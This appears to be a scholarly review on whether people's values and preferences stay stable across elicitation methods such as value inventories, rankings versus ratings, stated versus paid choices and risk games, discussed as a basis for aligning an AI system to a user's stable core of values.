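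Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that its supporters never explain the psychology of that agent. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden adds that responding to context is part of how people decide, so removing the context would not uncover a purer preference. In *Debiasing or regularisation*, Sugden (2022) calls the concepts of true preference and bias "empirically ungrounded".

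They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake, since price ranks the options objectively. There is no comparable way to rank an apple above a Mars bar, or a blunt comment above a gentle one. On this view, the assistant should stop looking for what the novelist really wants. In *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, a review of Sugden's book, Collins writes that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which bases policy on what people could agree to. The assistant might similarly keep both styles available and let the novelist choose each time.

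This critique weakens purification more than restriction, because P* needs no inner agent. Infante and colleagues' argument applies to P* only where pruning is involved, and even then a defender can often point to a fact, such as whether the person understood the options. Purifiers can also reply that "she would choose differently if she reasoned well" is a claim about her and doesn't require a second agent inside her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a form of purification, though Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

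Sugden's dispute with the purifiers partly depends on what people do when they notice an inconsistency. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2025) notes that Kahneman and Amos Tversky expected people to correct their departures from standard decision theory where possible. If the novelist saw her instruction beside her ratings and settled firmly on one of them, the assistant would have a reason to follow that choice, whether or not she has an inner agent.

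### The stable core as a constraint

Most of these objections are aimed at using the stable core as the whole target, so that an AI system acts only on what the core ranks. A defender could give it a smaller job. The core would rule replies out, and some other standard would choose among the rest. If R is the set of available replies, the permitted ones are:

M = {x ∈ R : there is no y ∈ R with y P* x}

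A reply is permitted unless another available reply ranks above it in the core. If R is finite and P* has no cycles, at least one reply is always permitted. This is because if you start with any reply and keep moving to one that ranks above it, you can never return to an earlier reply, so you eventually reach one with nothing above it.

Suppose that under every method the novelist ranks comments that identify the chapter's real problem above comments that don't. The core would then sort four possible replies like this:

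| Reply | Identifies the problem? | Tone | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chapter two is dull. Cut it." | Yes | Blunt | Yes |
| "The dialogue is good, but chapter two drags and I would cut it." | Yes | Gentle | Yes |
| "Chapter two is wonderful." | No | Gentle | No |
| "You can't write." | No | Blunt | No |

The core gives no basis for choosing between the first two replies. If it is a constraint rather than the whole target, the assistant can make that choice another way. It could follow the norms of its role and ask her, follow the pluralists and show her both replies, or go by her current setting.

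This arrangement resembles Kazeev and Phan's floor, which also sets limits first and leaves the rest open. But the floor is the same for everyone, whereas the core comes from one person's answers. If the novelist preferred flattery under every method, the core would rule out honest criticism, while the floor would require any feedback to be honest. The core protects her from a developer who thinks it knows better than she does, but it doesn't protect anyone else. A man who consistently wants to humiliate a colleague also has a stable core, so the reason to refuse him has to come from elsewhere, such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norm that a good assistant respects other people's values as well as its user's.

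The second standard also needs as much scrutiny as the core. If the core excludes only flattery and insults, nearly every real decision about the novelist's feedback depends on the second standard, which may depend just as heavily on how someone asked the question. A developer who then described the assistant as aligned with the novelist's stable values would be overstating how much the core determined the feedback.

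## Whether different inventories find the same values in the same person

A stable core of values can guide or constrain an AI system only if some values stay stable across elicitation methods. The easiest place to look for them is among people who have answered two value inventories, since they make similar judgments in both and don't have to give anything up. If their answers conflict, questionnaires are unlikely to agree any better with choices that require a sacrifice.

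### Two questionnaires from one theory

When Schwartz, Melech and colleagues gave 200 Israeli students both the value survey and the portrait questionnaire, the correlation between the two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 for conformity to 0.70 for stimulation. If scores follow a normal distribution, even a correlation of 0.70 means that about one student in four would rank in the top half of the class on one questionnaire and the bottom half on the other.

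Conditions for agreement were about as favourable as they could be, because the two instruments come from the same theory, cover the same ten values and use rating scales. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used measures that were a little less alike. They gave 1,027 Germans aged 30 to 50 the 21 portraits, a list of ten words based on Schwartz's survey, and nine life goals from an older tradition, such as having children or seeing the world. They then mapped the answers using Schwartz's method.

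Items from all three instruments mostly fell into Schwartz's four broad groups, but some individual values were not where the theory places them. The portraits of creative and independent people were separate from those about excitement and pleasure, although all of them should express openness to change. "Owning a house" landed between conservation and self-enhancement, which makes sense because a house is both a safe home and a sign of success. The researchers dropped that item. They chose the remaining items using one half of the sample and tested them on the other, so the match isn't just luck, but removing ambiguous items naturally makes an instrument fit a theory better.

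### Why ratings and rankings might disagree

People can rate every value as important, but a ranking makes them place some values above others. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) trace this difference to two ideas of what a value is. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn saw values as conceptions of what is desirable, and a person can find many things desirable at once. Rokeach saw holding a value as preferring one way of living to its opposite, which a ranking captures more directly.

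In best-worst scaling, people see a series of short lists and pick the most and least important value in each. If a value appears in five lists and someone picks it as most important three times and least important once, it scores (3 − 1)/5, or 0.4. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere randomly assigned 404 Western Australians to this task and 202 to Schwartz's rating survey.

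Benevolence came first in both groups, and stimulation, tradition and power came last, in that order. The ratings barely distinguished the values in the middle. Universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaged 4.36, whereas their best-worst scores ranged from 0.06 for security to 0.18 for self-direction. The gap between benevolence and universalism was 6% of the distance from the top value to the bottom one under ratings and 28% under best-worst choices, so the two methods imply very different trade-offs between those values.

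Much of the difference seems to come from how people use rating scales. Lee and colleagues also asked respondents how often they did twenty things, two for each value. The raw ratings had 86 significant correlations with behaviours that belonged to other values, because people who gave high ratings tended to give them to everything. Controlling for each person's average rating reduced this to 20, compared with 28 for the best-worst scores. After this correction, the ratings were about as specific as the best-worst scores.

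Since each person used only one method, this experiment can't show whether individuals would answer consistently across methods. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019), in *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach*, ran three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, using a best-worst version of the 19-value theory. In the third, they compared it with the revised portrait questionnaire and with behaviour that expresses each value. They report convergent and discriminant validity for all 19 values, so people who scored high on a value by one method tended to score high on the same value by the other. This is good evidence about how people compare with one another on each value, but it doesn't show how often one person would put the same value first both times.

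### The same people ranking and rating their work values

Moors and colleagues came closer to answering that. They asked 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel about 17 aspects of a job, twice, at least two months apart. The ranking version asked people to pick the three most important aspects and the least important one, and the rating version asked them to score each aspect from 1 to 5. Some people got a different format the second time, while others got the same one again, which gives a baseline for how much answers change even when the format doesn't.

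A statistical model sorted people into types by their pattern of answers. For ratings, it also adjusted for each person's general tendency to call things important. Both formats produced an intrinsic type, who cared most about interesting work that used their abilities, and an extrinsic type, who cared most about rewards and conditions such as job security, good hours and pleasant colleagues. The other types depended on the format. The table shows how people moved, as percentages of each group.

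| Format, first then second | People | Intrinsic both times or extrinsic both times | Switched between intrinsic and extrinsic | Some other type at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, ranking | 1,675 | 68.3 | 5.8 | 25.9 |
| Rating, rating | 1,678 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 57.9 |
| Rating, ranking | 1,104 | 41.7 | 3.5 | 54.8 |
| Ranking, rating | 1,035 | 45.3 | 3.9 | 50.8 |

Very few people switched between the intrinsic and extrinsic types when the format changed, and no more than when people ranked the same list again. Of those whom both formats placed in one of these two types, about 92% stayed in the same one. This is some of the best evidence for stable values, because the researchers changed only the format and kept the same 17 items. But it covers only about half the people. The rest were placed in another type at least once, so their results don't show consistently whether they valued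 a job's content more than its rewards. The percentages are also estimates corrected for errors in sorting people into types, and uncorrected answers would agree less.

Rankings and ratings disagreed most about good pay. Among intrinsic people, pay came third of the 17 aspects in the first round of rankings but tenth in the first round of ratings. Extrinsic people ranked it first but rated four other aspects higher, including equal treatment and job security. Moors and colleagues suspect that people find it acceptable to put pay in their top three, since nearly everyone works for a living, but are more reluctant to rate it above everything else. They could not check this. If they are right, measuring pay better would first require working out which of the two answers is shaped more by what people think is acceptable to say.

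People who rate everything alike are harder to interpret. About 13% of those who rated first did this, and when they had to rank two months later, they spread across the intrinsic, extrinsic and social types in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. Moors and colleagues conclude that forcing these people to choose does not bias the results for the group. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the individuals had priorities that the rating scale hid or, like Converse's respondents, answered because someone asked. Having the same people rank the list twice more would help distinguish these explanations, since invented priorities should change more between rankings.

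Earlier comparisons had similar results. According to Moors and colleagues, rankings and ratings matched in some studies among people who spread out their ratings without being told to. In other studies, the two formats matched on the most and least important values but not on those in between. Ranking a list first also made people distinguish more sharply between its items when they rated them, which is why the Dutch researchers waited two months.

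### Inventories built on different theories

The comparisons so far have used the same items, or nearly the same. Merk and colleagues gave 102 students their own ranking inventory of values at work and Schwartz's rating survey, which differ in both format and theory. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) gave 271 psychology students at Cardiff two surveys. One used 57 portraits to cover Schwartz's 19 values. The other was a short survey by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, whose theory groups 18 values by the needs they express and the goals they serve. The table gives the correlations between scales that should match, with both results where Schwartz's newer theory splits a value in two.

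| Schwartz value | With the work inventory (Merk and colleagues) | With Gouveia's survey (Hanel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.57 | No direct match |
| Achievement | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Self-direction | 0.41 | No direct match |
| Power | 0.40 | 0.59 and 0.54 |
| Benevolence | 0.34 | 0.42 and 0.37 |
| Conformity | 0.32 | 0.47 and 0.33 |
| Security | 0.25 | 0.47 and 0.29 |
| Tradition | 0.15 | 0.71 |
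| Hedonism | No direct match | 0.56 |
| Stimulation | No direct match | 0.47 |

Tradition has both the lowest and the highest correlation in the table, and wording explains much of the difference. Schwartz's original survey measures tradition partly with "humble", "devout" and "accepting my portion in life". A student could value all of these without wanting to carry on customs at the office, which is what the work inventory measures. The newer portraits measure humility separately and limit tradition to cultural, family and religious customs. Gouveia's matching scale consists of tradition, religiosity and obedience, so it and the newer tradition portraits measure largely the same thing. The humility portraits correlate with Gouveia's scale at only 0.25.

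A similar problem affects benevolence. Gouveia's nearest scale covers affection, belonging and support, and it correlates slightly more strongly with Schwartz's achievement scale (0.44) than with either half of benevolence. Wanting to be loved and supported differs from wanting to look after others, though a researcher could reasonably call both "caring about relationships".

The figures for Gouveia's survey are probably a little too high. Students answered both instruments on rating scales, and only 6 of the 114 correlations between them were negative, which suggests that a habit of ticking high numbers raised most of them. The table also includes only instruments that passed an initial screening, since Hanel and colleagues started with seven and dropped four. The scales in Geert Hofstede's survey of national culture had reliabilities of at most 0.29, which is unsurprising because he designed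 his questions to compare countries. The scales in a 1960 test of six value types had reliabilities of at most 0.26. Inglehart's materialism questions were also too weakly related to one another, and the scores from Rokeach's survey overlapped too much for the planned analysis.

Noise explains only part of the disagreement in Merk and colleagues' data. The eight correlations average 0.37, or about 0.52 after correcting each for the reliability of its two scales. When 72 students retook the work inventory about 15 weeks later, their scores correlated with their first ones at 0.77 to 0.90. Smallenbroek and colleagues found correlations of 0.48 to 0.69 over three and a half years among German peace activists who repeatedly answered the same ten-word list. Those scores are for broad groups of values, which tend to be steadier than scores for single values. Even so, people's scores seem to match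 more closely when they take the same inventory years apart than when they take two different inventories on the same day.

### Opposites agree better than neighbours

A single score is not always what a decision requires. Someone choosing between a promotion and a friend in trouble needs to know which way a person leans between achievement and benevolence, and the correlations that Merk and colleagues published are enough to work out how well two inventories agree on that. If every score is standardised, the correlation between the two inventories' measures of the difference between values A and B is:

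r_diff = (r_AA + r_BB − r_AB − r_BA) / (2 · √((1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)))

Here r_AA and r_BB are the convergent correlations for the two values, r_AB and r_BA are the correlations between one value on the first inventory and the other value on the second, and s₁ and s₂ are the correlations between the two values within each inventory. For achievement and benevolence, r_AB, r_BA, s₁ and s₂ are all negative, so the result is (0.54 + 0.34 + 0.32 + 0.44) / (2 · √(1.52 × 1.11)), or 0.63, which is higher than the convergent correlation for either value alone.

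| Comparison | First value alone | Second value alone | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement and benevolence | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Universalism and power | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Benevolence and self-direction | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Self-direction and tradition | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Universalism and benevolence | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Achievement and power | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
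| Tradition and conformity | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Inventories agree well on the difference between a person's scores for two opposing values, because subtracting one score from the other removes the person's general habits in using the scale, and because each score is separate evidence about the same conflict. Tradition is the clearest example. Its scores alone hardly converge, but the two inventories agree fairly well about who leans towards independence and who leans towards tradition. For neighbouring values, subtraction removes most of what the inventories had in common and leaves mainly noise and effects of wording. Some instruments can't even separate neighbouring values. *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' portrait value questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues) describes analyses in which three pairs of values correlated so highly that researchers proposed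 merging them.

These figures come from 102 students, so small differences between rows mean little. They also compare students with one another, so a student who leans towards achievement more than most may still put benevolence first. The correlation of 0.54 for both helping others (benevolence) and independence (self-direction) means that about 68% of people fall on the same side of the median on both inventories. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but it would be a poor basis for overriding what a particular person asks for.

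### Sorting words instead of rating them

All these methods measure how important a value is. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, instead asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil how similar values are in meaning. The researchers built a map from the answers to each task, then rotated and resized it to match Schwartz's circle as closely as possible. As with a correlation, a fit of 1 is a perfect match.

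| Task | People | Fit to the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the similarity of the ten basic values in pairs | 111 in Britain, 69 in Brazil | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| Judge 16 specific values in pairs | 109 | 0.86 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten basic ones | 156 | 0.80 |
| Place 57 values on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 in Britain, 86 in Brazil | 0.73 and 0.72 |
| Arrange 57 values freely on a screen | 152 | 0.71 |
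| Compare 57 values with the four broad groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Sort 57 values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |

The circle appears in some form in every task, but it is less clear when people have more freedom. In the pile-sorting task it nearly became a single line, with values that concern other people at one end and values that concern oneself at the other. Coelho and colleagues think this happened partly because some people made only a few large piles.

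The people who arranged values on a screen also rated how important each one was to them, and the map from their ratings matched the map from their arrangements at 0.74. This could support the view that values are stable, since two very different methods found the same structure. It could also count against that view, because if people produce roughly the same circle from the meanings of the words alone, the circle in their importance ratings may show mainly that they understand the words. Someone who made up every answer on the spot would still tend to give "wealth" and "social power" similar ratings.

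Meaning can't be the whole explanation. Coelho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pakizeh and others, which found that how similar two values were in meaning was only modestly related to how close people's ratings of their importance were (similarity correlated at −0.26 with the gap in ratings). The circle also describes groups better than individuals. Of the 152 people who arranged the values, 90 (59%) produced a map that matched the circle better than chance, and people with more education were more likely to do so. Schwartz might reply that abstract words are hard for some people, as he found in South Africa and Uganda, and that portraits would have given a clearer result.

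### Friends and free writing

Friends or relatives can rate a person using the same portraits. This removes the person's own wish to look good, so close agreement with the person's own answers would be harder to dismiss as self-flattery. But friends see what someone does and have to guess why, such as whether long hours at the office are a sign of ambition or of debt, so disagreement would be harder to interpret.

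Researchers can also look for people's values without a questionnaire, in diaries or posts that they wrote for other reasons. But text has its own method effects, because people write about what is on their minds. Someone who has always been safe may value security highly but never mention it. A low security score from that person's writing and a high one from a questionnaire can then both be reasonable.

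### What happens as methods grow less alike

Agreement falls as methods become less alike. Correlations for single values range from 0.66 to 0.88 when people repeat Schwartz's portraits after two weeks, from 0.44 to 0.70 between his two questionnaires, and from 0.15 to 0.57 between his survey and the work inventory. Results were weaker still for a less similar task, in which Hanel and colleagues' students also chose how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. Generous choices correlated at 0.24 with valuing equality and justice, and at 0.06 with valuing care for people close to them.

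However, the fall has more to do with content than with format. Few values reversed outright when the same items were ranked instead of rated, but the figure for tradition fell from 0.71 to 0.15 when its definition differed between instruments. This favours the view that people have stable values over the construction view, that the question creates them, at least for broad conflicts such as novelty against custom. The construction view better explains the results for good pay, which moved up or down the list with the format although the wording stayed the same.

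The circle is more robust than any individual's scores, but it is also less informative about any one person because it partly reflects what the words mean. Comparisons between opposing values are the most useful candidates for a stable core, and an inventory that forces people to choose is probably a better source for these comparisons than one that lets people call everything important. The table shows where agreement is strongest and weakest in each of the four senses of stability.

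| Sense | Strongest agreement | Weakest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The four broad groups, across ratings, best-worst choices and most similarity tasks | The exact places of self-direction and security; pile sorting |
| Order | In group averages, benevolence first and power last; in individuals, the content of a job against its rewards | Values in the middle of the list; good pay |
| Position | Stimulation between Schwartz's two questionnaires (0.70); universalism (0.57) and achievement (0.54) between his survey and the work inventory | Tradition (0.15) and security (0.25) between the same two; differences between neighbouring values |
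| Magnitude | None, since ratings, ranks and best-worst scores share no unit | The size of the gap between benevolence and universalism |

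## Whether what people say they value matches what they choose

Two questionnaires can agree because people describe themselves in both. Comparing statements with choices is a harder test, since a choice can require giving up money, time or other people's approval. If people hold stable values, those who say they care most about helping others should also help more often, and researchers should be able to trace any remaining gap between what people say and do to noise or circumstances. If people instead construct their answers, the gap should depend on how the questions and choices are presented.

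### Values and everyday behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, tested whether each of Schwartz's ten values is associated with common, recurrent behaviour. They chose behaviours in advance that should each mainly express one value, then measured how important each value was to people and how often they performed each behaviour. Later studies in the same tradition count acts such as doing risky things for the thrill of it (stimulation) and celebrating religious holidays (tradition).

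Across three studies, stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz think social pressure explains much of this difference. For example, nearly everyone looks after a sick relative, including people who rate benevolence low, because others would think badly of them if they didn't, so this behaviour can't show who values benevolence more. There is little social pressure for or against skydiving, so whether people do it depends more on how much they value stimulation.

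Benevolence comes first in the common ranking that Schwartz and Bardi found across nations, yet its correlation with what individuals do is among the weakest of any value. Social pressure could explain both facts if people learn to praise and practise kindness whatever they privately feel. Maio and Olson's theory that values are truisms would also explain both, and we can't tell from these correlations which explanation is right.

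By contrast, scores for tradition barely converged between Schwartz's survey and the German work inventory, yet tradition is one of the two values most closely tied to behaviour. Random answers would not predict behaviour, so this supports the explanation that the two inventories disagreed because they defined tradition differently.

If social pressure hides the effect of values, values should matter more where norms are weak. Elster and Ron tested this in two experiments on environmental behaviour, with 762 and 564 people, reported in *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values*. They induced either personal values or social norms, and compared "tight" cultural contexts with "loose" ones, which have weak norms and tolerate people who break them. As predicted, only the personal values affected behaviour in loose contexts, though not all of their predictions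 held.

The link between values and behaviour is also stronger among people who rate a value highly. Lee, Bardi and colleagues found this in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* by estimating the correlation separately at different levels of importance, instead of averaging over everyone. It held both for behaviours chosen to express values and for some that circumstances tightly constrain, such as how much of their budget people spend on clothes and shoes. Converse found something similar in political surveys, where people who raised an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it. A person's top values may therefore belong in a stable core even when the same values predict behaviour only weakly across a whole population.

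Values that concern other people seem to be the most consistent across measures. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries. Socially focused values, motives and traits were generally associated with more prosocial behaviour and attitudes, and this relation varied little across countries or across measures of the predictors and outcomes. Self-focused values and motives also tended to be associated with prosocial outcomes, but the strength of that relation varied considerably by country and measure. A consistent relation can still be weak, so these findings are compatible with the marginal result for benevolence.

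In most of these studies, people report from memory how often they did something over months or a year, so they may remember their behaviour as closer to their stated values than it was. To reduce this problem, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants described what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them while doing it. They reported 9,416 acts in total. In a companion study, 703 people reported how often they did 209 ordinary activities that were not selected for their connection with values. Both studies found meaningful links between values and behaviour.

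Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters to them during a particular act). Someone who values benevolence highly is more sensitive than others to situations that call for it, but doesn't act benevolently all day. On this account, a single selfish choice is weak evidence about whether a person's stated values are real, much weaker than a long record of choices.

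Even a long record of behaviour can mislead an observer who doesn't know the motives behind it. Skimina and colleagues describe how opposing values can lead different people to the same act. For instance, one person might give to charity out of concern for strangers and another to gain status. If the two motives are equally common, charitable giving will correlate with neither, even though values motivated every donation. An AI system that learned values from behaviour alone would have the same problem.

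### What people say they would pay

Economists compare statements with choices more directly, by asking some people what they would pay for something and making others actually pay. The gap between the two amounts is called hypothetical bias. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 studies and found that people overstated their payments by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, used 28 studies that had asked for both amounts in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, a typical overstatement of about 35%, but a few studies with very large ratios pulled the mean up to 2.60.

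If people exaggerated how much they value everything by the same proportion, their answers would be too high but still in the right order. The order can change if they exaggerate some things more than others. Suppose someone would really pay $25 for a keyboard and $20 to protect a wetland. If they overstate the first amount by a third and triple the second, they will say $33 and $60, and the survey will wrongly rank the wetland first. A person who wants to look good has more reason to exaggerate about the wetland than about the keyboard.

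Several techniques reduce hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would pay when the payment isn't real. In *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods* (1999), Cummings and Taylor read people a script explaining the bias and asked them to answer as if the payment were real. In their experiments, this brought hypothetical answers into line with real ones. In *Do Explicit Warnings Eliminate the Hypothetical Bias in Elicitation Procedures?* (2001), List found that a similar warning in sports card auctions worked on inexperienced buyers but not on experienced dealers. Other researchers ask people how certain they are and count a "yes" only from those who are sure, or tell respondents that their answers will influence a real policy.

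These results favour the stable-values view more than the construction view. The script moved answers towards what other people actually paid, rather than in an arbitrary direction, as we would expect if people had a fair idea of what the good was worth to them and needed a reason to report it carefully. The certainty method offers weaker support because researchers have to choose how certain a respondent must be for an answer to count. They can set that threshold by comparing answers with real payments for a similar good, but this is hardest for goods such as wetlands, which nobody sells to individual householders and for which surveys are most needed.

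### Risk and generosity

Willingness to take risks is a useful test case because psychologists and economists have measured it in many ways. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of three kinds. Participants described their own attitude to risk, played games for money, and reported how often they did risky things in daily life, such as smoking.

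Self-descriptions correlated only weakly with choices in the games. The self-descriptions agreed with one another well enough for the researchers to extract a general factor of risk preference, which also extended to real activities. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, their scores on this factor were very stable, while their performance in the games was much less so. What people said about themselves was both steadier and more closely related to their lives than their choices for money, which challenges the assumption that such choices show what people are really like.

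People's risk preferences also differed from one game to another. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Pedroni, Frey and colleagues compared six games using the same 1,507 people. In one, players pump up a virtual balloon that earns more as it grows and pays nothing if it bursts. In others, they choose between lotteries. Risk preferences were inconsistent across the games both in absolute terms and in rank, so a player who was bolder than most in one game could easily be more cautious than most in the next.

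Holzmeister and Stefan (2021), in *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle Revisited*, gave the same participants four common tasks for measuring risk preferences. The participants' estimated preferences varied between tasks about as much as those of simulated people who chose at random. Although this looks like strong evidence that no preference exists, the participants were surprisingly well aware that they had taken more risk in some tasks than in others. Holzmeister and Stefan conclude that it may be wrong to call such choices inconsistent. A person could reasonably want to be cautious in one task and gamble in another, but this explanation becomes unfalsifiable if it can be applied to every disagreement between tasks.

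Studies of generosity give similar results. Economists often measure generosity with games in which a player divides money with a stranger. *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2019) compared people's choices in several such games with how they acted when given a chance to be helpful or generous outside the game, and with what they said they had done in the past. Choices in the games explained both poorly. A player in a laboratory knows that an experimenter will see the result, has just received the money, and can't know whether the stranger needs it. The games may therefore be a bad measure of how a person treats others, even though the choices involve real money.

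Researchers can make what people say agree better with what they choose by selecting survey questions that predict choices. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes the Global Preferences Survey, which measures patience, risk-taking, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity in about 80,000 people from 76 countries. Its designers first had 409 students in Bonn make choices for real money and answer a long list of survey questions, then kept the combination of questions that best predicted the choices. One question they kept asks how much of a windfall the respondent would give to a good cause.

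This is a sensible way to build a short survey, and it shows that statements can provide much of the same information as paid choices. It is weaker evidence that statements and choices generally agree, because the designers dropped the questions that predicted choices badly. They also calibrated the survey against laboratory choices, which Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found to be poor predictors of generosity outside the laboratory.

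### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have records of a huge number of users' choices. Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, or how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users in February 2023 with the most recent posts from the accounts those users followed, and had the users rate both sets.

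Among the political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's posts made them feel worse about the other side. When asked, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but did not prefer its political posts, even though Twitter had inferred from their behaviour that they wanted them.

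Clicks are free and take a fraction of a second, so replying to an infuriating post is barely a choice, because the user gives up almost nothing. When Milli and colleagues instead ordered posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users may also have seen fewer posts from people they disagreed with. A user who values both calm and open-mindedness would have reason to dislike either feed.

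### How a stable preference can give two different answers

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that two methods will usually give different results if one is noisier than the other, even when each person's preference is exactly the same under both. In most of these comparisons, researchers see different results and ask what is wrong with the people or the methods, so they are often mistaken in treating the results as evidence that preferences differ.

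They start with a person who compares a lottery with a sure sum *y*. The person has a true indifference value, *y\**, which is the sum they consider exactly as good as the lottery. In a choice task they take the sure sum if it exceeds *y\** plus some random error, ε_c. In a valuation task they name a price for the lottery, which is *y\** plus a different random error, ε_v. The probability that each method favours the sure sum is then:

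P_choice = F_c(y − y\*) and P_valuation = F_v(y − y\*)

F_c and F_v are the error distributions. If they differ, the two probabilities will generally differ, even though *y\** is the same in both.

Suppose a 50% chance of $30 is really worth $12 to someone, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $8 when choosing and $2 when naming a price. The table shows how often they would appear to prefer the sure sum under each method.

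| Sure sum offered | Favoured by choice | Favoured by valuation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | 16% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 60% | 84% |

The noisier method gives results closer to 50%, so an experimenter would wrongly conclude that choosing makes people more cautious if the sure sum were $10, and bolder if it were $14. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that, under common assumptions about a whole population, the two percentages match only when the sure sum equals the population's average indifference value. Experimenters seldom know that value in advance, so stable preferences will rarely produce equal percentages.

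### Which results stable preferences allow

If the percentages needn't be equal, researchers have to work out which combinations stable preferences allow. O'Donoghue and colleagues call these combinations the attainable set. They can be plotted in a square, with the percentage choosing the safer option on the horizontal axis and the percentage whose valuations favour it on the vertical axis. Each possible experimental result is a point in the square, and the attainable set is the region of results that stable preferences can produce.

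If the errors only have to average zero, the region covers nearly the whole square and no result could count against stability. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore assume that errors are symmetric, so that a person is as likely to err upwards as downwards by any given amount. A person must then favour the option they really prefer, whether safer or riskier, at least half the time under both methods, so their results have to fall in the top right or bottom left quarter of the square.

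Groups can produce more patterns than individuals can, because their members differ. For example, suppose half the participants slightly prefer the risky option. They choose almost at random but nearly always value the risky option more highly, so about half of them choose the safe option and almost none value it more. The other half of the participants slightly prefer the safe option. They choose it nearly every time, but only about half of them value it more highly. Overall, about 75% choose the safe option and only 25% value it more highly, even though everyone's preference is stable. Such a mix can't produce a gap of more than 50 percentage points between choices and valuations.

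That example works only if people who prefer the risky option happen to make noisy choices and people who prefer the safe option happen to give noisy valuations. The attainable set is smaller if errors are unrelated to preferences. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, it shrinks further, to the two quarters that apply to an individual.

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments, 314 on preference reversals and nine comparing single choices with lists of choices. They also used 424 newer experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made both choices and valuations. The safer option did better in choices than in valuations in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the newer ones, the pattern Lichtenstein and Slovic made famous. The table shows how often the results were too inconsistent with stable preferences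 to be explained by chance.

| Assumptions about noise and preferences | Share of the square allowed | Earlier experiments rejected | Newer experiments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in both methods | Diagonal line only | 67% | 55% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3/4 | 3% | 0% |
| Noise is also unrelated to preferences | 2/3 | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences are also symmetric | 1/2 | 20% | 12% |

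The usual test, shown in the first row, rejects stable preferences in most experiments. When the analysis allows the two methods to have different amounts of noise, between 80% and 100% of experiments are compatible with stable preferences.

However, results can easily be compatible with stability when the region covers half the square. Before allowing for sampling error, 45% of the earlier experiments fall outside the smallest region, compared with an expected 50% of points placed at random in the square. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind have little power to detect instability.

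The tests can still rule out symmetric noise as the full explanation for some results. In the road-safety study by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, support for the programme that saved more lives was 63 points higher when people chose between programmes than when they filled in the missing number. Symmetric noise can't produce a gap that large, even under the loosest assumptions. Unless sampling error was very large, something in the method changed how people weighed lives against money. In most experiments with bets, symmetric noise could account for the gap.

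### What data on the same people add

The newer experiments link each person's choices to their own valuations, which allows sharper tests. If preferences are stable, most people should take the safer option when it is worth more than the average valuation implies and refuse it when it is worth less. In the first case 64.5% took it, and in the second 63.6% refused it. About 70% of the 68,448 observations were of the second kind, where noisier choices alone would make the safer option look more popular in choices than in valuations. This may explain much of the usual gap in these data.

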